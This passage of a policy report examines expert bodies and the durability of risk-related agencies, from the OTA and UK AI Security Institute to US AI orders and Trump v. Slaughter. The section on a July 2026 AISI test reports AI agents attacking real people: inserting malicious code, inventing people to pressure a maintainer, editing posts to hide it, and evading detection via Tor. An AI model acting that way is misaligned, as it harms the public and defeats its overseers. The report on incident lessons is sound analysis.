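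Several of these dealt with global catastrophic risks. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) described what attacks of different sizes would do to American and Soviet cities. A 1993 study of weapons proliferation estimated that one aircraft spreading 100 kilograms of anthrax spores over Washington on a calm, clear night could kill between one and three million people. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. Carter, who had access to classified material, concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to guide national policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but the office refused after asking outside experts to review it.

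The missile defence paper shows why a legislature might want its own analysts, since no Pentagon employee could easily have published it. The paper also made enemies for the office, which some Republicans already thought was too close to Democrats such as Edward Kennedy, an early chairman of its board. Others complained that a two-year study can arrive after the vote it was meant to inform.

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they began with Congress itself. The House cut its committee staff by a third. It voted to keep a smaller version of the Office of Technology Assessment, but the final budget left out the money, and the office closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the office's 1972 statute, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the Senate did not agree.

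No single body replaced the Office of Technology Assessment. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions quickly but does less original technical work. Congress can also commission reports from the National Academies, a private body of eminent scientists, but these authoritative reports are often slow to arrive. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, began technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science team in 2019, which now has more than a hundred people. Congress has therefore recovered much of what it lost in staff numbers, but it still lacks a board where legislators from both parties choose the questions together, which gave some of them a reason to read the answers.

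Britain and Germany set up smaller offices that have lasted longer. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology opened in 1989 with money from outside donors, and Parliament took over the funding a few years later. Its advisers, with help from visiting doctoral students, mostly write short briefings that members can read before a debate. The German Bundestag has contracted out its office's work since 1990 to a research institute in Karlsruhe, which writes long studies. Members from all the parties choose the subjects by consensus, so a study rarely looks partisan. In 2011 the German office studied what would happen in a long, widespread power cut and found that supplies of essentials such as food and water would begin to fail within days. Both offices can explain published science well, but neither has a right to company secrets comparable to the Joint Committee's right to nuclear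 secrets, so neither could say what an unreleased AI model can do.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain put its technical expertise on AI in the executive, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development was surprising "even to them".

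The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023 and gave £100 million. It took its present form that November, under the name AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it three jobs: testing advanced models, doing safety research and passing information between companies and governments. It would not act as a regulator, certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

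The department planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, according to its research budgets (DSIT, 2025). Those sums are meant to maintain current operations, so the plan does not expand the institute even though the technology it tests is advancing quickly. Even so, £60 million is more than three times the last budget of the Office of Technology Assessment in cash terms, and the institute covers one technology while the Office covered all of them.

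AISI has used the money to hire staff who are unusual for a government body. It lists more than 100 technical employees, and its leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ. It also has priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting top specialists despite paying less than industry, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

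Access to models is less secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model. Companies have often cooperated anyway. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But after Andy Burnham became prime minister that July, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). A foreign government can also restrict access. Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* describes the alarm outside the United States when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable.

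Ministers can reshape the UK's AI Security Institute without a vote. In 2023 its planned tests included checks for biased outputs and discrimination. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, used a written statement to change "Safety" to "Security" in its name and to say that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). When a peer asked that October whether the institute would receive binding regulatory functions, the government promised none (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), and the long-delayed AI bill has not provided any.

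The institute can nevertheless reach the prime minister quickly. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

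Findings about particular dangers also spread quickly. On 1 December the institute published the network-security result described earlier, in which two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the models found routes nobody had deliberately planted, and that the tests ran with the models' cyber safeguards off. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that by the next day Britain's cyber security agency was telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

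The institute has been much less accessible to Parliament. In September 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the institute's director to complain that a meeting the committee had requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date the institute then offered fell in a parliamentary recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, but nobody had a duty to keep Byrne fully and currently informed.

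### An AI test that reached real people

In July 2026 the institute made a serious mistake in its own specialty. Its staff were comparing two simulated networks by having seven AI models make 122 attempts to break into them. They switched off the companies' filters against hacking and gave the models access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it.

In ten of the runs, an AI agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Another agent posted messages on a public site offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task,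 and later agents used the accounts it left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and investigators found no resulting harm.

AISI acknowledges several misjudgements. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, so the activity continued from 25 to 28 July, when general security software detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped everything within an hour.

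They also published what had happened, informed the people affected and planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Many organisations would have said less. Still, their error was about how a capable model behaves when a task is hard, which is the subject they know best. An alert member of the public stopped the worst attempt.

### How expert advice goes wrong

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to avoid offending the company. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a result for this reason, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had, because they lack access to the models and cannot repeat the tests. Recruiting from the companies creates a subtler form of dependence. Someone who learned to test models at OpenAI brings skills that the government badly needs, along with the industry's habits. Before July 2026,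 frontier AI tests commonly ran with open internet access and disabled filters, so a colleague hired from another laboratory might not have thought to object.

Covid-19 exposed shared assumptions on a much larger scale. In 2019 an international index ranked Britain second in the world for its readiness for epidemics. Britain's main pandemic plan dated from 2011 and assumed that the next pandemic would be influenza. The government's public risk register of 2017 allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only about 100 from any other new infectious disease. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

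The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that "groupthink" had often undermined the advice to ministers. Specialists on the advisory groups did not have enough freedom to dissent, and ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did too little to challenge it. The plan focused on coping with a disease that had already spread and included too little on stopping the spread. Hallett recommended using "red teams" of outsiders to attack the prevailing plan, and creating an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

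Planning for influenza was sensible because it had caused most of the previous century's pandemics. The mistake was to plan for almost nothing else, though this is more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Adding more experts of the same kind would not have corrected it.

If three advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90 per cent of the time. But if all three rely on the same model of how a disease spreads, they will be right or wrong together, and consulting three is no better than consulting one.

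Officials also tend to neglect dangers they cannot quantify. American agencies generally have to compare the costs and benefits of a major rule before issuing it. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a paper for the Institute for Law and AI, found no public cost-benefit analysis in which an agency tried to value preventing bioterrorism, mitigating pandemics or controlling a hostile AI. Courts have sometimes let agencies treat a small, uncertain risk of disaster as zero.

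The estimated chance of a catastrophe can determine whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. A biosafety rule might cost $200 million a year and halve the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million Americans. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, the rule saves an average of 50 lives a year. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure that American agencies use, the benefit is $650 million and the rule passes. If the chance is 1 in a million, the benefit is $65 million and the rule fails. An agency that leaves the pandemic out of its analysis because nobody can agree on the chance is in effect treating that chance as zero.

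One response is the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires officials to avoid the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Phillips-Robins rejects it because catastrophe could often follow from either allowing or forbidding an activity. Research on new pathogens, for example, might start a pandemic or provide the means to stop one, so the principle doesn't settle whether officials should allow it. Some economists object that any probability assigned to such dangers is a guess. Phillips-Robins answers that officials cannot avoid guessing, because even doing nothing depends on an assumption about how likely the danger is.

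This answer shows that officials act as if they had a probability in mind, but not that the probability is reliable. Phillips-Robins partly concedes this. Climate scientists, for example, have given about a 5 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than five degrees. The data do not settle whether the chance of more than ten degrees is negligible or above 1 per cent, which depends on the shape of the probability curve beyond five degrees. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to publish their numbers with the uncertainties, and also to make a case in words that does not depend on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

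Better calculations will not help if nobody starts the analysis. Phillips-Robins notes that about a third of agency regulations come from explicit congressional requirements, and that most of the rest are routine updates of older rules. Neither route obviously covers a new kind of catastrophe. The paper proposes an executive order requiring relevant agencies to report every year on the catastrophic and existential risks in their field, partly so that Congress and the public would notice them. Three months after the paper appeared, Congress passed the statute ordering an assessment of such risks, but only once every ten years.

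### Do legislators need to be experts?

Few legislators can check a virologist's calculations, and elections are a poor way to find those who can. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested five things a layperson can look at without redoing the experts' work: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of them, what interests they have, and how often they have been right before.

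Existential risk removes much of the last one, since nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Counting how many experts agree is also unreliable when they share a source, as the example of the three advisers shows. Legislators can still examine experts' interests and arguments, and are often good at it. Members of the Joint Committee did not have to understand fast breeder reactors to see that the commission was hiding its own advisers' doubts. In October 2021, nearly three years before Hallett's report, two House of Commons committees criticised groupthink in the government's early response to Covid-19. But they did so only after the disaster, which would be too late for an existential one.

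In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when people can safely rely on someone who knows more than they do. The adviser must know the subject, and must either want the same outcome as the listener or have some outside reason to be honest, such as a penalty for lying or a good chance that someone will check. A legislature can create those outside reasons by statute. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by hiding a bad test result, and there is a one in five chance that an inspector would find out. The penalty has to exceed $500 million for the company to lose money, on average, by hiding the result. If inspectors checked every result, a penalty just over $100 million would be enough.

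A statute can also make an expert body harder to ignore. British ministers must reply publicly to the Climate Change Committee's progress reports, for example, but are not required to respond to AISI.

Somebody has to design such arrangements and notice when they stop working, so a legislature needs a few experts of its own. After the incident in July 2026, a member could usefully have asked AISI when it last reviewed its decision to allow open internet access. Asking this would have required no knowledge of machine learning, but the member would probably have needed an adviser who knew that the decision existed. A small permanent staff with a legal right to information would probably help a parliament more than teaching its members computer science. The staff should include people who have not worked for the industry, and the committee they serve should not be responsible for helping that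 industry grow.

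## Durability: what survives a change of government

A parliament that hires its own experts cannot be sure that a later one will keep them. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, but left its statute in force. Anyone asking whether a measure lasts therefore has to specify which part they mean, such as its statute or its funding.

A policy has four parts that can last or fail separately: the legal text (a statute, rule or order), the office that carries it out, the money and staff that limit what the office can do, and the effect on what laboratories, companies and officials do. Advocates want the effect, but the text is the easiest part to check, and a law can remain in force when the office responsible for it has no staff.

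| Measure | Legal text | Institution | Money and staff | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Some of its projects continue | Varies by project | Companies' reporting duty ended |
| US AI testing centre, 2023 | No statute | Open, under its third name | $10 million a year, no permanent head | Still tests, with a changed mission |
| Nuclear test law, 1992 | Ban lapsed in 1998 | Weapons laboratories continue | Well funded | No US test explosion since 1992 |
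| Asteroid survey law, 2005 | In force | NASA | Too little for many years | Under half the objects found |
| White House pandemic office, 2022 | In force | Exists in law | Almost no staff in 2025 | Probably slight |
| Israel's commission, 2001 | Repealed in 2010 | Closed | None after 2006 | Ended |
| Hungary's commissioner, 2007 | Replaced from 2012 | Reduced to a deputy's post | Smaller | Weaker |

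### Revoking an order and repealing a statute

New presidents usually revoke several of their predecessors' executive orders in their first week. Repealing a statute takes a new bill, which must pass both chambers of Congress and survive a possible veto. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

Suppose a new president wants to close an office, and each chamber of Congress has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing. If an order created the office, it will close. If a statute created it and the chambers decide independently, the chance of closure falls to 36 per cent. In practice, members of the same party tend to want the same thing, so the chambers' decisions are not independent, and a statute gives less protection when the president's party controls both.

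Delegated rules fall between the two in durability. An agency that wants to withdraw one normally has to repeat the slow process that produced it, but does not need a vote in Congress.

In a parliamentary system, repeal is much easier. A government with a reliable majority can often undo its predecessor's statute within months.

### How long American agencies last

Political scientists used to describe government agencies as practically immortal. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman studied 421 agencies that had existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had closed. But his sample left out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it overrepresented agencies that survived.

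*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) corrected for this by using the government's official manual to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out purely advisory bodies and research institutions. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 listed agencies had ended. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but it is 59 per cent, as he reports in a later study.

An agency counted as ended if the government abolished it, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Lewis estimated each agency's hazard rate, the probability that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then, and how much different conditions raise or lower that rate.

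Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in any given year as those created by executive action. If the yearly risk were a constant 3 per cent for agencies created by statute and 6 per cent for those created by executive action, 74 per cent of the statutory agencies would last ten years, compared with 54 per cent of the others.

An agency's risk of termination was also about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created, and roughly twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created while one party controlled both were about 20 per cent less likely to last ten years if the other party later controlled both.

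Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, examined features that Congress uses to limit a president's control over agencies. Creating an agency by statute raised its chance of lasting fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points. Agencies that could avoid the normal White House review of their budget requests had almost a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, against 20 per cent for others. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had a 35 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, against 25 per cent for others. Agencies that had to include members of both parties were more than twice as likely as others to last fifty years.

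Lewis gives two reasons why agencies created by statute or shielded from presidents last longer. First, more people have to agree to end a statutory agency: the committees that wrote its law, the committees that fund it, both chambers and the president. Second, an agency shielded from presidents stays closer to what the middle of Congress wants, and because that changes slowly, legislators have less reason to abolish the agency. As evidence for the second reason, Lewis notes that agencies with fixed terms and party-balance requirements tended to last longer, even though neither feature makes an agency harder to abolish.

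These are correlations. Lewis controlled for an agency's size, its type of work and whether government was divided when it opened, but Congress may still write statutes mainly for the agencies with the strongest support, which would have lasted longer anyway. The fifty-year figures are also projections, since only agencies created in 1946 and 1947 could have reached fifty years by the end of the data. Closing an agency did not always set back its cause. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four smaller narcotics agencies, and the people who wanted stricter enforcement got more of it.

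Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of being abolished does not fall steadily with age. They argue that politicians end agencies only after learning how they perform. If an office has had three quiet years, politicians may not have seen enough of its performance to decide whether to keep it.

British ministers can close most executive agencies without a vote in Parliament. Between 1989 and 2012, they tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and an agency that met its performance targets was no less likely to be closed than one that missed them. Doing good work on a catastrophic risk may therefore do little to protect an agency from closure.

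### The AI order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023. It gave dozens of tasks to federal agencies and, unusually for an order, placed a duty on private companies. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the Commerce Department and hand over the results of safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require this. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports regular, but it never finished it.

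Donald Trump revoked the order, then less than 15 months old, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he told officials to review everything they had done under it.

Some of what the order started has survived. It led to a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power and data they could not otherwise afford. In June 2026 a House committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to put the resource into statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Trump administration also kept the chief AI officers whom agencies had appointed under Biden. Researchers would have complained if they had lost their computing time, and agencies still needed somebody to manage their use of AI. The reporting duty had no comparable group of users, and the companies that had to comply were glad when it ended.

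### A testing centre with three names

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. The institute had no statute of its own, so its survival after January 2025 depended on whether the new administration wanted it.

The administration kept the US AI Safety Institute, but on different terms. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce quoted him as complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Brad Carson, whose advocacy group had supported the institute, was more positive. Chris MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Carson thought its core mission had continued under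 a new name.

Both descriptions are partly true. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mission still includes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But the centre must now also assess foreign competitors and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre got the name in that title, its third, after Trump's September 2026 order to replace "artificial" with "super".

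The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and dismissed him within days, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

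The centre still publishes some work, although ABC News also reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing. NIST lists a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, open for comment until 22 February 2027, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026. However, the models named in the 2026 entries are all Chinese, so members who want to know how the centre rates the latest American models have good reason to keep asking.

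The centre would count as a single surviving agency under Lewis's definition, because it never left NIST. But someone who joined in 2023 to test American models for dangerous abilities might think the centre had changed.

A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call, the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

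The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not guarantee its funding. Congress authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another, which it passes each year. The committee vote was also an early step. Unless the full House and Senate pass the bill before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

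On 29 June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Federal Trade Commissioners' protection from dismissal at will. The dispute began in March 2025, when Trump removed two commissioners because their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

In 1935 the Supreme Court had upheld the commissioners' protection from dismissal, reasoning that their work resembled a legislature's or a court's and involved no executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of the nine justices, rejected that description. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, he argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, that officials who use it act as the president's deputies, and that a president who cannot dismiss them cannot be answerable for what they do. The commission makes binding rules, prosecutes companies and decides cases, and Roberts counted all three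 as executive.

The Federal Reserve kept its protection by only five votes to four, in *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. The majority cited a tradition of shielding monetary policy from politics, dating back to the first national banks, founded in 1791 and 1816. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

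The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects policy to swing more between administrations as a result. Lewis's data come from a period when commissioners generally had the old protection, so his estimates for fixed terms may no longer hold. Abolishing a commission still takes an act of Congress. But if commissions now follow each president's wishes, centrist members of Congress will have less reason to defend them, and on Lewis's theory the commissions should become less durable.

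### Consequences for an independent AI regulator

Politicians in both parties have suggested an independent body to license frontier AI, and in 2023 the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for one. After *Slaughter*, Congress could still create such a body, but probably could not stop a president from dismissing its members at will. Licensing a model means applying a law to a private company, which the Court treats as executive power. The exception for the Federal Reserve is unlikely to help, because it relies on a historical tradition that began with the First Bank of the United States in 1791, and an AI regulator would have no comparable history.

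The Congressional Research Service lists other tools Congress can use: Senate approval of appointees, detailed procedures, quorum rules and supermajority requirements. If a five-member AI commission could have no more than three members from one party and needed four votes for every decision, the president's party could not act alone. But a president could dismiss the two opposition members, leaving the commission with too few members to decide anything.

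The effect of a paralysed commission depends on how Congress wrote the rest of the law. If nobody may release a frontier model without a licence, paralysis blocks every release, and the president has a strong reason to fill the empty seats. If companies may release a model unless the commission objects, they can release any model they like while it is paralysed. Legislators who can no longer protect the commissioners should therefore pay close attention to what the law requires when the commission does nothing.

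The heads of a body that only tests models and publishes results might keep some protection from dismissal by the president, because the body would not be enforcing anything against a company. The Court did not settle this, and Gibson Dunn notes that it also left open whether presidents may dismiss the heads of legislative-branch bodies. Congress could place a testing office in the legislative branch, beside its audit office. But the Court ruled in 1986 that officials whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, so such an office could report that a model was dangerous but could not forbid its release.

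The ruling concerns only the federal executive, so it does not affect state regulators. For a federal regulator, the more dependable protection is now a statute with precise duties that a court can enforce whoever is in charge. Such a regulator would resemble the low-discretion agency that Dovis and colleagues favour for other reasons.

### Nuclear tests: a practice that outlived its law

In 1992 Congress attached a restriction on nuclear tests to a large spending bill. President George H. W. Bush disliked the restriction but signed the bill that October because it contained other things he wanted, including money for a particle accelerator in Texas. The law stopped all tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more, mainly to check the safety and reliability of weapons. It banned tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country carried one out after that date.

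President Bill Clinton never used the 15 tests. He extended the pause in 1993 and in 1996 signed a treaty banning all test explosions, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. By then the statutory ban had ended, because India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, which met the condition Congress had set in the law for ending it.

The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 23 September 1992. For most of that time, no statute or ratified treaty has forbidden such explosions, so each president since Clinton has in effect chosen to continue the pause.

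The 1992 law probably helped the halt in nuclear testing last by giving the weapons laboratories less reason to want tests. They needed another way to show that ageing warheads still worked, and Congress gave them billions of dollars for supercomputers, lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. This gave the laboratories a well-funded alternative to testing, and their directors have told successive presidents that they do not need to resume. The Nevada test site also ran down, so a full test would take two or three years to prepare. The halt lasted for reasons unrelated to the law as well. Russia and China also stopped testing, and an American test would give them an excuse to resume. They would learn more from new tests than the Americans would.

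This kind of durability can end without a vote. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests did not involve nuclear explosions, but the 1992 law would not have prevented Trump from ordering one.

### Asteroids: a deadline without the money

In December 2005, Congress passed a statute requiring NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across within 15 years. An asteroid of that size could destroy a large city or devastate a region. By the deadline at the end of 2020, astronomers had found about 40 per cent. By late 2025, they had found roughly 11,000 of an estimated 25,000, or about 44 per cent.

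The law and the programme stayed in place, but when NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford a new survey on the scale required, Congress did not provide the money. In 2009 the agency was spending only about $4 million a year on finding asteroids. That budget rose to around $40 million by 2014 and more than $150 million by the end of the decade, partly because a 20-metre asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people.

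The missed deadline still helped the scientists who wanted a better telescope, because they could tell Congress that NASA was failing to meet a legal duty. That is a stronger argument than saying a telescope would be nice to have. NASA eventually agreed to build NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to reach the 90 per cent goal. In 2022 it delayed the launch by two years, to late 2027 at the earliest, to help pay for other missions. If all goes well, the survey will reach its target almost twenty years late.

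NASA did much better on an earlier goal. In 1998, under pressure from Congress but without a comparable statute, it set out to find 90 per cent of the objects more than a kilometre across within ten years. It reached 90 per cent in about 2011. This was the more important target, since asteroids of that size could cause a worldwide catastrophe. It was also far easier to meet, because large asteroids are brighter and there are only about a thousand of them.

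### The pandemic office that Congress put into law

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Barack Obama created a global health security team on the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy. President Donald Trump's national security adviser broke it up in 2018 and moved its members to other teams. Covid-19 appeared less than two years later, and President Joe Biden restored the team in 2021.

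In December 2022 Congress tried to prevent a repeat by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force general, and coordinated the response to bird flu in American dairy cattle.

After Trump returned in January 2025, the office's staff left, and for months almost nobody replaced them. Gerald Parker, the White House biosecurity official whom many people expected to run the office, resigned in July 2025. All of this happened while the statute remained in force, without Trump needing to abolish the office.

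In 2018 the White House closed its pandemic team, and in 2025 it left an office created by statute unstaffed. The two decisions may have had similar practical effects for anyone preparing for a pandemic. But the statute lets a future president staff the office without new legislation. It also lets members of Congress complain that the president is disregarding the law, although that is of limited use while the president's party controls both chambers. Legislators could have attached consequences to leaving the office empty, such as withholding some other White House money until the president appointed a director.

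### Israel and Hungary: parliaments that changed their minds

Israel's parliament created its Commission for Future Generations by statute in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to run it. The commission could delay bills and demand information from the government. Members of parliament came to resent the delays and the cost. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, they did not appoint a successor, and in 2010 they repealed the law.

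Hungary's commissioner lasted an even shorter time. Parliament created the post in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp to it in 2008. Two years later Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats, enough to replace the constitution. From January 2012 Fidesz merged the separate ombudsmen into one office, where the commissioner for future generations became a deputy with less power to act alone. Fülöp resigned that year.

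Both posts were based in statute, but neither could survive a parliament that no longer wanted it, because no separately elected president or second chamber could block that parliament.

Both could also obstruct a government, which gave politicians a reason to weaken them. Finland's Committee for the Future, which mostly writes reports, has existed since 1993. This suggests that bodies with less power may last longer, but the Welsh commissioner has stronger powers than the Finnish committee and has lasted since 2016.

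Lewis (2004) mentions that parties in parliamentary systems try to protect their policies by delivering benefits early, spreading them widely and helping recipients organise, so that a reversal would lose votes. Pensions are easy to protect this way, but a commissioner for future generations is not, because the people who benefit most have not been born. Such an office has a better chance of finding defenders if it also helps living people. Fülöp's office did so by taking up complaints about pollution, but it still did not find enough defenders.

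### The cost of durability

A law that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct. Lewis gives the example of Harry Truman, who as a senator in the 1930s wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways because transport "should be no political football". As president, he found transport policy split among agencies he could not direct, and he came to support a single department that would have undone some of his own work.

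Thresholds written into a statute can stop making sense even if they were sensible at first. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists at the time could detect only fairly large traces. As their instruments improved, the ban began to cover traces whose risk was negligible, including residues of some pesticides in processed food. Officials tried to allow the smallest risks, but a court ruled in 1992 that the law did not permit this. Scientists had already warned that the rule could keep newer, safer pesticides off the market while older ones remained. Congress removed pesticide residues from the ban in 1996.

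A fixed number would become outdated much sooner for AI. Suppose a statute covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, as Biden's order did, and better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After five years, a developer could match the original model with about 4 × 10²³ calculations. The law would then miss dangerous small models while still applying to large ones that might be harmless by the standards of the time.

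Legislators can let an agency update a numerical threshold in the law, but the agency could then raise it until the law covered nobody. They can also give the law an expiry date, which forces a review but helps anyone who would rather have no law. In September 2023, months after the government ended the Covid-19 emergency, parts of the main American statute on pandemic preparedness expired because Congress had not agreed on a renewal. It is safer to require a review by a fixed date and keep the old rule in force until legislators replace it.

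Weak laws are as hard to repeal as strong ones. Roll Call mentions a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would put the testing centre into statute and also displace many state AI laws. If Congress passed such a package and its federal safety rules proved too lenient, the states could not fill the gap, and tightening the rules would take another act of Congress. Congress would also find it hard to take back powers it had given to a regulator. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto any bill that reduced the regulatory power now under presidential control, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to take back powers it had granted by simple majority.

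## Misuse and capture: who controls the decision-makers

Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to take back a power it has granted, so advocates of granting one should think about the worst person who might later hold it. A president with discretion over a technology can use that discretion to reward friends and punish critics. Legislators depend on the people who pay for their campaigns. Expert bodies are prone to capture, in which the industry they are supposed to control comes to steer them.

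### Testing AI models without a statute

Executive Order 14409 let developers choose whether to submit their models for testing. The legal website Just Security pointed out that a compulsory licence would have needed statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have blocked one without it.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department used another power, export controls, to make the company suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). The general public lost access too, presumably because the company could not check every user's nationality. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch.

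Conner's October analysis of the "de facto" licensing system repeated an argument he had made in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He thinks the steps together amounted to licensing, though none did alone. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June.

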